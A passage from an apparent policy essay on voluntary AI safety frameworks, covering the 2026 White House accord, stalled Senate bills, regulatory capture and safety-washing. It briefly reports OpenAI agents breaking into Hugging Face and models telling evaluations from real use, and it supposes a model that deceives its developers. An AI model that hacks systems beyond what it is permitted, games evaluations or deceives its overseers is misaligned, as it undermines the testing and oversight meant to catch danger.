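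But a president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and Donald Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress had not passed a law to replace it. The commitments and the order might have made a law seem less urgent, but Congress would probably not have passed one without them either, because it was struggling to agree on any technology regulation.

In the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047, both sides could use the companies' promises. Opponents could argue that developers were already testing their models and that the state should leave the matter to the federal government. OpenAI did ask for federal rules instead. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it only required large developers to test their models for catastrophic risk, which they had already committed to doing. A company that had published such a commitment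 would have had difficulty arguing that the tests were impossible.

In July 2024 Anthropic proposed that the bill leave more to the companies, with California holding developers responsible for catastrophes they caused rather than enforcing detailed standards in advance. Wiener accepted part of this, dropping a planned state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

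Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He also wrote that companies should have to adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences, so he evidently did not think voluntary policies were enough. The frameworks may have made it easier to argue for a lighter bill, but they do not seem to have caused the veto.

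California, New York and Illinois have all since passed laws requiring frameworks, so voluntary frameworks have not prevented binding law altogether. But the three laws let developers choose their own thresholds, and legislators might have set thresholds themselves if the companies had not offered a ready-made alternative. They might also have found the subject too difficult and passed nothing. Nobody can know which would have happened, but for the first such law in the country, the second outcome seems at least as likely.

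### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is a more plausible example of a voluntary framework holding off binding law. Six leading companies signed it together, which comes close to the industry-wide participation that had the largest effect in the experiments. They also signed when the public was unusually alarmed about AI, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and several developers had called for a slower pace.

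Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a plan with four points:

- The companies will adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended.
- They will give the staff who oversee this enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems.
- They will have outsiders assess their controls.
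- An independent committee of each company's board will review reports on progress.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to the accord's text, some of the measures may later be codified, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start".

On 3 December officials met the signatories to discuss how to carry it out. CNA reported the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

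| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. A journalist can ask a company on 1 January who its auditor is. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important. The milestones also do not specify how strict the minimum standards must be. The board committees are due to meet by the standards' deadline, so some may have very little compliance to review.

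### The bill that failed on the same day

On the day of the signing, a Republican senator blocked an AI safety bill. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Warner's office said that Ted Cruz objected.

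The bill's prospects were already bad before the accord was signed, so the timing doesn't show that the accord was to blame. Earlier on the day of the signing, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that Cruz's negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the subject, expected no committee vote on their bill before the midterm elections. Two weeks earlier, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), the same reporters had called the window for passing a law before the elections "essentially shut".

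Another bill had failed in the same way on 16 September. Republican senator John Kennedy wanted to require a "kill switch" for advanced AI systems, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul argued that Congress should first understand the technology better, and worried that the requirement might extend to medical software.

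Other opponents also gave reasons unrelated to voluntary pledges. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* quoted one Republican congressman who favoured limited government and another who wanted to let the private sector compete first. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Trump wrote on 14 September that strong regulation could drive the industry into bankruptcy. He also called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He had rejected a law before anyone signed the accord, although the accord then gave him an alternative to offer.

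There is also little sign that voluntary measures satisfied the people asking for a binding law. Under Executive Order 14409, the government already ran a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August, Sen. Warner and four other Democratic senators still complained about the opaque standards behind the administration's decisions (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner pushed his bill in September and, after Cruz blocked it, promised to keep pushing it.

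Voters also still cared about AI in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which most voters called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted. The poll is only rough evidence of views on safety laws, since people may oppose a data center because of its electricity use. But if the accord reassured the public about AI in general, it didn't do so enough to keep the subject out of the election.

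Two months after signing the accord, Dario Amodei called for a law with power over releases and training. This doesn't fit well with the idea that Anthropic signed to avoid such a law, though the other five companies may have had different motives.

The Paris call of November 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles are further pledges from this period. Each new pledge gives opponents of regulation another example of progress to cite, even if the companies that signed it also want a law.

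### Where federal law stands

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. The most developed proposal is probably the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would mainly require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN).

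That last power goes far beyond the accord. So does a Senate proposal that Stan (2026) described two weeks before the signing in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies, which would legally oblige them to take reasonable precautions, and to let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The companies therefore knew that legislators were considering much stricter rules, even if those rules had little chance of passing before the elections.

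The elections improved the chances of some kind of law. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majority from January 2027 at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. However, most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the Democrats still can't pass a law that Trump and nearly all Republicans oppose.

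Federal preemption would remove state rules more directly than a voluntary pledge, but its supporters have not yet managed to pass it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Privacy Daily, *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, 2025). That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding some funding from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Such an order can lead to lawsuits and put pressure on states, but it does not repeal their laws.

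The House package that the FRONTIER Act came from would have preempted, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena that the package would have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. Her reworked bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If the federal law required an audit every two years, for example, Illinois could probably keep its annual audits under the reworked bill, but might have lost them under the House package.

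### Telling forestalling from making do

A company might make a voluntary pledge to prevent a law, or because no law can pass and a pledge is better than nothing. The pledge could have the same wording in both cases, but the law's chance of passing may help tell them apart. In the numerical example, the companies had no need to offer anything when a campaign had a 40% chance of success or less. A pledge made when a law has almost no chance of passing therefore probably has some other purpose, such as reassuring customers or pleasing the president.

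In September 2026, Congress was about to leave Washington without passing an AI law, so by this test the accord was not an attempt to stop one. But companies also plan for the next Congress. If the signatories expected the Democrats to win in November, they had a good reason to show progress before January.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 partly because, it said, the political climate had turned against regulation. The timing fits two explanations equally well. The forestalling model predicts that companies will offer less when a law becomes less likely, so a critic could count the decision as evidence for that model. But Anthropic had hoped its promise would help bring about regulation, and a company with that aim would also see less point in a burdensome promise once regulation looked unlikely.

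Changes of mind among legislators would be stronger evidence. A senator who always opposed regulation and now cites the accord hasn't changed position. If a senator who sponsored a safety bill withdrew support because of the accord, and said so, that would be much harder to explain unless the accord was forestalling legislation. Researchers could also adapt the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues by telling a random half of a group of legislative staff about the accord and its milestones, then asking everyone whether they support mandatory audits.

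The reworked FRONTIER Act may soon provide a real-world test, because the new Congress begins just as the accord's milestones fall due. Companies that wanted a law all along could help legislators make their new audits a legal requirement. If companies instead cite those audits as a reason to reject the bill, and enough of its former supporters agree, the accord will have held off a law. A veto by Trump would be much weaker evidence of the accord's effect, since he opposed such laws before the companies promised anything.

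## Do rules written by leading companies protect them from competitors?

A company that asks legislators to turn its safety practices into law may be sincere, but it may also want an advantage over its rivals. The companies that signed the White House accord have already agreed to hire auditors, so a law requiring audits would mainly raise costs for other companies.

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. Critics use the term for two nearly opposite complaints about leading AI companies: that they want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply, and that they want weak rules that cost them little.

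### Why a company might want regulation

The charge that companies use rules to keep out competitors goes back to the economist George Stigler. His paper *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry could ask the state for cash instead, but every new firm would then claim a share. Rules that keep new firms out protect the profits of existing ones. When Stigler wrote, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

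Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000. A heavy truck damages the road in either case, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railways.

Such rules can survive in a democracy because a few large producers can organise much more easily than millions of consumers. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added an explanation of how such rules gain public support. Baptists wanted limits on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same limits because they made money from illegal sales. In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear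 a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be companies that profit from having fewer rivals. A company that profits this way can also employ people who fear a catastrophe, and its support for the rules doesn't show that those people are wrong about the danger.

The two charges predict different lobbying:

| Issue in a bill | A company that wants a moat | A company that wants weak rules |
|---|---|---|
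| Who must comply | Everyone, including small and open-weight developers | As few developers as possible |
| Duties | Licences and expensive tests | Descriptions of the company's own policy |
| Penalties | High enough to frighten new firms | Low or none |
| State laws, if Congress does nothing | Supports them | Tries to block them |

A company can also combine the two by asking for a law that requires only what it already does but its rivals do not.

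### What policy experts said in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts which of these things AI companies were doing. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

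Most of these experts worried that companies would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said developers had not yet built businesses worth protecting. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars.

Agenda-setting was the channel of influence mentioned most often, in 15 interviews. Experts gave Anthropic's RSP and the White House commitments of 2023 as examples, because lawmakers can get ideas from such policies about what regulation should look like. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, and withholding or selectively releasing information in nine. The social and technical status of executives and influence through the media each came up in seven.

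These numbers show how many interviewees mentioned a channel, which is a poor guide to how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their doubts about moats are also out of date, because by October 2025 Anthropic had a business to protect, with revenue running at $7 billion a year.

Later research also suggests that companies seek weak rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of what they regard as capture mechanisms. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The first two would do little to help a company that wanted strict rules for its rivals.

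### Sacks and Ferguson

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fears about where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing".

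A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, without naming Sacks. He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is a good answer about SB 53, but Sacks was complaining about state regulation in general.

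Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is suspicious of regulation more broadly. In *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he cited Stigler and warned that established firms use regulations to exclude potential rivals. On 15 September 2026, he spoke about AI companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption from antitrust law. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and named no company, but Amodei had asked for such an exemption four days earlier so that rivals could discuss slowing down.

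There is good reason to be suspicious when leading companies agree to slow down and also support a law that would slow other developers. Those developers could otherwise overtake them, so the law makes the agreement much safer for the leaders. A cartel would want such a law, but so would a company that sincerely wanted to slow AI development, since a slowdown that covered only the most careful developers would achieve little.

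Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Antitrust experts replied that the law already allowed companies to coordinate to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Whether the request was anticompetitive therefore depends largely on what a waiver would permit beyond such talks. Sharing test results would be fairly harmless, but agreeing on release dates would need much closer scrutiny.

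Those who accuse leading companies of regulatory capture can have interests of their own. Aidan Gomez, who also criticised Amodei's plan as an attempt by incumbents to shape the rules, co-founded Cohere, a smaller competitor. Wei and colleagues had already questioned whether companies were sincere when their accusations of capture seemed to serve their own interests.

### What compliance would cost different developers

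Suppose a law requires every developer to have a framework, publish reports and pay for an annual audit. Together these cost $10 million a year, whatever the developer's size. The law also requires developers to monitor users for misuse, which costs 1% of revenue. The figures in this table are invented and in millions of dollars.

| | Large developer | Small developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
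| Annual revenue | 20,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Framework, reports and audit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Monitoring | 200 | 1 | Not possible for copies that others run |
| Total as a share of revenue | 1.05% | 11% | 20%, before any monitoring |

The large developer pays the most money, but its burden is by far the lightest relative to its size. The open-weight developer also can't monitor how its model is used, because anyone can download the model and run it independently. A law that required such monitoring would effectively ban releasing the weights.

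Actual laws remove much of this disadvantage. The $500 million revenue threshold in the three state laws would exempt both the small and the open-weight developer in the table from having a framework. The burden would then be heaviest just above the threshold, where a developer with $510 million in revenue would spend about 2% of it on the fixed costs, compared with 0.05% for the large developer. The European Union's presumption of systemic risk depends on computing power instead, so a company with little revenue could fall under it.

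Compliance also costs little compared with building a leading model. Spending $10 million on compliance would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Ferguson said the cost of building a competitive model appears to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The same $10 million would add 20% to the cost of a $50 million run. But if models become cheaper because they need less computation, some will fall below the 10²⁶ operations at which the California and New York laws begin to apply.

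The exemptions for small developers do not prove good motives, because California might have included them whatever Anthropic wanted. Stigler noticed that politics tends to favour small firms, which have votes and sympathy. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. Still, a company trying to burden startups would be unlikely to propose exempting them.

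The charge that leading companies' rules protect them from competitors is stronger for open-weight models. In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse. Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, so their signatures are evidence against an industry-wide plan to shut out open ones.

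Amodei responded in a post published by Anthropic that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but that he had never wanted such a ban. He asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic would still benefit if open models failed those tests more often, which seems likely because their developers can't withdraw them or reliably keep safeguards in place. If someone independent designed the tests, though, that benefit would come from a real difference in risk.

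### What the signatories asked for and what they signed

The White House accord is a better test of the charge that the companies' rules are weak, because two of the companies had recently asked for stronger ones. AI Central, a newsletter that regards the companies' safety campaign as regulatory capture, argues that the accord is weaker than what any signatory had publicly demanded.

| Subject | Position before the accord | What the accord contains |
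|---|---|---|
| Pace | Anthropic's chief executive wanted a slowdown | Nothing |
| Outside checks | He also wanted evaluators embedded in the companies | An external auditor, which each company chooses |
| Testing | Anthropic wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models | Internal monitoring of capabilities |
| Binding law | OpenAI had dropped its opposition to Californian safety bills | A remark that some measures may later become law |

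The comparison supports AI Central's claim for Anthropic and, less clearly, for OpenAI. The newsletter names no specific demands by the other four companies, and one of them, Nvidia, had spent part of the summer arguing against one kind of regulation.

Signing a weak accord also doesn't show that a company wanted a weak law, since Trump may have offered nothing stronger. Anthropic's lobbying is more informative. Amodei called for a stricter law in November, and the company had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, even though the ban would have spared it a good deal of regulation. Both count against the charge that it wants weak rules. But it had also successfully pressed California to weaken SB 1047 in 2024, so its record is mixed.

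Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, dismissed the accord because she considers self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). AI Central fears that the accord will also protect its signatories from competitors if it becomes law, because smaller developers lack the safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight that the signatories already have. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that mostly welcomed the accord, objected that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them.

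### When a rule that helps incumbents is still a good rule

A rule can favour large companies and still make the public safer. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug regulation, which requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective. Large firms can afford this much more easily than small ones, but few people would conclude that drug companies should stop testing.

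Suppose a testing rule for AI prevents $500 million of expected harm a year but drives out several small developers, so that customers pay the remaining companies $100 million more. The incumbents gain, but the public is still $400 million better off than with no rule. Now suppose that exempting weak models would reduce the harm prevented to $490 million and the extra cost to customers to $10 million, leaving the public $480 million better off than with no rule. If incumbents successfully lobbied against the exemption, they would gain up to $90 million in extra sales and leave the public $80 million worse off. To detect capture, we need to compare a rule with the best available alternative as well as with no rule.

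Wei and colleagues call a policy capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence caused it. Influence alone is not enough, because regulators often need a company's expertise. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who lack expertise get it from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. If a developer says that a test is unworkable, legislators need a way to check. If an independent laboratory tried to run the test and couldn't, that would support the developer's claim. If the laboratory ran it without much trouble and legislators dropped the test anyway after meeting the company, that would be good evidence of capture.

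Private lobbying records would also help show whether a rule was meant to protect leading companies, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Provisions like the Texan truck limits would be evidence too, because their details make sense only as protection from competition. A law requiring tests of any model able to help build a biological weapon would address a real danger, even if it mostly burdened open-weight developers. But if the law required a licence for every open-weight model, including those too weak to help anybody build a weapon, it would be much harder to explain without the interests of companies that sell closed models.

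## Do frameworks make companies look safer than they are?

A safety framework can be good for business even if it doesn't keep competitors out. People who believe a developer is careful may be more willing to work there, buy its models or leave it unregulated. Critics call this safety-washing when the developer is less careful than people think.

The word "safetywashing" comes from "greenwashing". Jay Westerveld, a field biologist, coined "greenwash" in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, proposed the AI version because the growth of AI safety was giving people a similar reason to exaggerate. A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018. Some researchers now use it for a different problem, as in *Safety Washing*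 (2026), which applies it to tests that overestimate how safe a model is.

A company can safety-wash with a safeguard that works, if the safeguard leads people to overestimate the company's other precautions. Similarly, a hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels probably does save some water, but it can also make the hotel seem greener than it is.

### A test for safety-washing

A framework contributes to safety-washing if three things are true:

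1. Someone forms a belief about the company's safety because of the framework.
2. The belief is more favourable than the facts.
3. The company gains from it.

The test does not consider the company's intent. If an engineer turned down another job because she thought a company would pause for safety, she has lost that job whether the company deceived her or just failed to notice her mistake. A company can also mislead people by honestly reporting good results from safety evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing evaluations from real use, so developers can miss dangerous abilities before release.

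*Beware safety washing*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes several harms that result when a company looks safer than it is. People work for or fund projects they would otherwise avoid, and others prepare less because they think the problem is under control. The company also has less reason to do expensive safety work once it already has credit for it.

One reader of that post objected that we can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The accusation could therefore become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different approach. This is a difficulty for the second part of the test, because it is much harder to show that a company's model is more dangerous than people believe than to show that the company skipped an evaluation it had promised.

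### Who relies on a framework?

The best-documented audience is recruits, since Drake Thomas has acknowledged that the RSP helped bring people worried about safety to Anthropic. The old RSP seems to meet all three parts of the test for anyone who joined because they thought the company would pause even if its rivals did not. It is unclear how many people joined for that reason.

Legislators have cited frameworks too, but there is less evidence that the frameworks misled them. In California, supporters of SB 1047 and SB 53 pointed to the companies' promises as a reason to pass a law. A better example of safety-washing would be a legislator who voted against a safety law because she wrongly thought the companies' frameworks made it unnecessary. Opponents of recent federal bills mostly gave other reasons.

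There is little public evidence about how customers and investors use frameworks. A business that builds a product on another company's model could read that company's framework to judge its risks, and an investor could do the same before buying shares. To show safety-washing, we would need something like a sales presentation that cited the framework, and evidence that a buyer relied on it and got a less careful supplier than expected.

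### How good are the documents?

Readers who assume that a framework resembles the safety rules of an airline or a nuclear plant are probably giving the company too much credit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, later revised), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared twelve frameworks with how such industries manage risk. They work or have worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies.

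The overall score is based on 65 weighted criteria in four groups, with each group counting for a quarter. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for partial coverage with few details, 50% for decent coverage with important gaps, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies.

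| Area | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its RSP, which still contained the pause commitment. The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best treatment of each criterion from the twelve frameworks.

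Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. They scored much lower for looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, with nine at 0% and the other three at no more than 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so all twelve scored 0% for that.

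None of the companies stated what probability of disaster it would accept, either. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But a company could use that definition whether it accepted a 1% chance of such harm or a one-in-a-million chance.

Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company takes 18% of the precautions it should. The 54% figure is more damaging, because it suggests that companies could promise much more than they do. It may slightly overstate how much more, because a company whose models are far from dangerous can easily make strict promises, and on 16 of the 65 criteria the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues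 consider the leading developers.

SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

### Why a good document can mislead

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but, according to Stelling and colleagues, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. Conversely, a company with excellent but unpublished procedures would score too low.

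The researchers also checked whether a company had described a procedure, but could not tell whether the procedure was any good. A company can earn a high mark for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no model will reach it before release. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had earlier proposed grades from A to F on seven broader criteria, such as robustness. These grades come closer to measuring quality, but they depend more on the grader's opinion.

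Rankings can therefore change when graders look beyond the framework. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website whose scores also cover areas such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

A detailed passage can also distract from what a framework leaves out. Amazon wrote nearly three pages about its security infrastructure, down to the encryption standards, and got the highest score for protecting its models from theft, but it scored 11% on identifying risks. Amazon may simply have written about what it knows best, but a reader impressed by those three pages could easily overestimate the rest of its safety work.

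### What environmental reports reveal about publication

*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) defines greenwashing as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while holding back the bad news. A company can therefore greenwash using only true statements. Royal Caribbean, for instance, advertised its advanced wastewater treatment systems when only three of its 26 cruise ships had them, the ones that sailed under Alaska's strict laws.

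Lyon and Maxwell also describe a case in which publication seems to have replaced better conduct. From 1995 to 2003, American electric utilities could report cuts in greenhouse gases to a voluntary government programme, and they could report single projects while leaving out their total emissions. The participants reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and the emissions of utilities outside the programme fell. The case shows that a company can report real improvements while its overall record gets worse. It doesn't prove that the programme made anyone pollute more, since utilities with rising emissions may have been keener to join.

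In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel measured this kind of reporting. In their example, a railway causes 27 kinds of pollution and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 cause only 51% of the damage, the railway looks far more open than it is, and its selective disclosure score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

The study applied the measure to 4,750 companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage reported less selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny, for example from environmental groups. This is probably because heavy polluters expect someone to check. But the study measured whether reports were representative, not whether pollution fell.

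Nobody could calculate such a score for an AI company today. Marquis and Toffel could add up different pollutants because economists had estimated the cost of a tonne of each, but there are no agreed figures for comparing a gap in a company's biological safeguards with a gap in its protection against hackers. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) points out that environmental reports leave companies more room for strategic wording than financial reports because they are less standardised. Safety frameworks are even less standardised than environmental reports.

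Outsiders can learn more from a company's silence if they know that it has run a test. Suppose there are 100 companies, half of which have models that would pass. Fifty companies chosen at random run the test. The 25 that pass publish the result, and the 25 that fail say nothing. Of the 75 silent companies, 25 have models that would pass, so an outsider should put the chance that a silent company's model would pass at one in three. If 90 companies had run the test, 45 would publish a pass and 55 would be silent, of which only five would have models that would pass. The chance would then be 9%, so a company would gain almost nothing by hiding a failure.

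A framework can help here even if it doesn't require the company to publish anything. If a company promises to run a particular test every six months, people can ask for the result and draw their own conclusions if the company refuses to share it. But seven of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for committing to regular evaluations.

Publishing safety reports is most likely to improve a company's conduct when the company must cover a fixed list of dangers, outsiders know which tests it has run, and someone with influence over it reads the results. If the company can pick its own topics and nobody checks, it can publish a good report instead of improving its conduct, because the report takes less effort.

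### Could criticism make companies say less?

Defenders of frameworks can reply that without them, outsiders would not find most of these gaps. People could accuse xAI of breaking a promise over Grok 4 only because it had published one. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments but never published a framework don't appear in the scores, so they look better than Cohere, which scored 8%. Graders could fix this by listing those companies at 0%.

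Critics can also discourage honesty. Lyon and Maxwell note that BP, which often advertised its efforts against global warming, drew more anger from activists than Exxon, which had long been sceptical about climate change. In their model, activists punish companies that publish good news and hide bad news. Some companies respond by publishing both, but others "clam up".

How a company responds to pressure to publish its test results depends partly on its reputation. Suppose it has one good result and one bad one. If people already think the company is careful, the good result adds little and the bad one could hurt a lot, so it may prefer to publish neither. If people think it is careless, it has more to gain from the good result and less to lose from the bad one, so pressure is more likely to make it publish both. Campaigners might therefore get more information by pressing a developer with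 a poor reputation than by pressing one with a good reputation, such as Anthropic.

This is a good reason to go easier on a company that reports its own failures, as Anthropic did in October 2024, than on one whose failures outsiders uncover, but a weaker reason to avoid criticism altogether. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, silence works best when outsiders don't know whether the company has any results, and a company required to run tests can't plausibly claim to have none. In California, large developers also can't respond to criticism by withdrawing their frameworks, although they can make them vaguer.

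### Incomplete or misleading?

Every framework leaves something out, so a low score alone doesn't show safety-washing. It also matters whether readers can see the gap. Cohere said openly that it was excluding radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves on their own, because it considered the research on them immature. That may be a serious mistake, but readers of the document won't think Cohere has those risks covered. By contrast, xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gave no details, so readers can't tell how good its security is.

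What the company knew also matters. If it has never tested a model's ability to deceive people, a framework that doesn't mention deception is only incomplete. If it ran the test, got an alarming result and published only its reassuring results on other dangers, it has misled its readers. A company also misleads people if its recruiters describe a goal as a binding promise, or if its managers learn that new staff have misunderstood the policy and don't correct them. This conduct may or may not be illegal.

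Most of the evidence on these points is inside the company, in test logs, drafts and messages to job candidates. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations. In August xAI published the final framework without the thresholds. If it removed them because it had decided they were badly designed, the final version is merely less complete than the draft. If it removed them to avoid admitting that Grok 4 had crossed them, it was safety-washing. Outsiders can see that the thresholds are gone, but they would need xAI's internal records to find out why.

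## Do frameworks make continued scaling look acceptable?

A framework can do harm even if the company is honest about it and follows it fully. "Scaling" means building more capable models, mostly by using more computing power. A framework usually lets a company keep scaling until a test result requires it to stop. Critics object that this makes it normal to build more dangerous systems and leaves everyone else to prove when that should end. This legitimation charge differs from the charge of safety-washing because it doesn't depend on anyone having a false belief about the company.

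Suppose a company has thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, tests a new model properly and finds that it crosses neither. An outside researcher suspects that the model deceives its developers. The company has followed its policy, so the researcher has to show that something is wrong, and the company keeps building in the meantime. If the burden of proof were on the company, it would have to stop building unless it could show that the model was safe.

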